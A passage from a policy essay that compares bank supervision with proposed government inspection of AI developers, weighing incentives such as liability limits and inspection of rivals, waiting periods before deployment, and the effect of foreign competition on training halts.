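The benefits also help to justify supervision. People with insured deposits have little reason to monitor a bank's risks, so the government has to do it for them. This argument hardly applies to AI developers, which have no equivalent insurance. The other main argument for bank regulation is that a failure can hurt people who had no dealings with the bank, and this applies to AI at least as strongly. A government can justify protecting those people without offering the company anything in return. Mine owners, for example, have to admit inspectors even though they don't get deposit insurance or emergency loans.

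A bargain would still make inspection easier. Tarullo observes that banks may fix problems more diligently when they need approval for a merger. Congress could offer developers several things in return for cooperation:

| Possible benefit | Attraction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to train large models, as Wills proposes | The inspectorate would have strong leverage | Developers can already train them without permission |
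| Eligibility for government contracts | The government could introduce it quickly | Developers with enough private customers could refuse |
| Help against foreign hackers | Companies and the public would both benefit | Companies may not trust intelligence agencies with their secrets |
| Limits on liability for accidents | It could be worth billions of dollars | Developers might take more risks |
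| Inspection of rivals | A cautious company could slow down with less fear | It works only if every major rival must take part |

The last benefit seems the most promising, because it costs taxpayers little and does not reward carelessness. It is also close to Amodei's original reason for proposing embedded evaluators. Congress could add a smaller incentive by linking inspection to Amodei's proposed waiting period. A developer that had fixed every serious problem inspectors found might wait 60 days before using a new model for research, and one that had not might wait 90.

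The lack of a ready-made bargain weakens the political case for inspectors more than the safety case. Developers have less to lose than banks do by resisting, so Congress would need to rely more on penalties.

### Competitors abroad

Inspectors at American AI developers would see a smaller share of the relevant risks than bank supervisors do. A foreign bank that opens a branch in New York comes under American supervision, but a foreign AI developer with no office in the United States can still publish its model's weights online for Americans to download.

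Companies also worry that they will lose their lead if they are cautious. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls restraint by one company alone "a strategic liability" and takes as its model the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses in enforcing them. Bank regulators agree on capital standards through a similar forum, the Basel Committee. AI has no equivalent, although Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

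A country can inspect its own AI developers without an international agreement. American supervisors had examined banks for more than a century before the first Basel capital standards in 1988. Most of an AI inspector's work, such as reading logs and testing the monitoring, would barely slow a developer down. Better security could help American companies keep their lead by making their models harder to steal.

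Foreign competition is a better argument against long halts. By some estimates, American models are 90 days ahead of Chinese ones, and a 45-day order would use up half of that lead. But the order would stop only one run at one company. Other American developers could continue, so the company would probably lose more from the halt than the country would.
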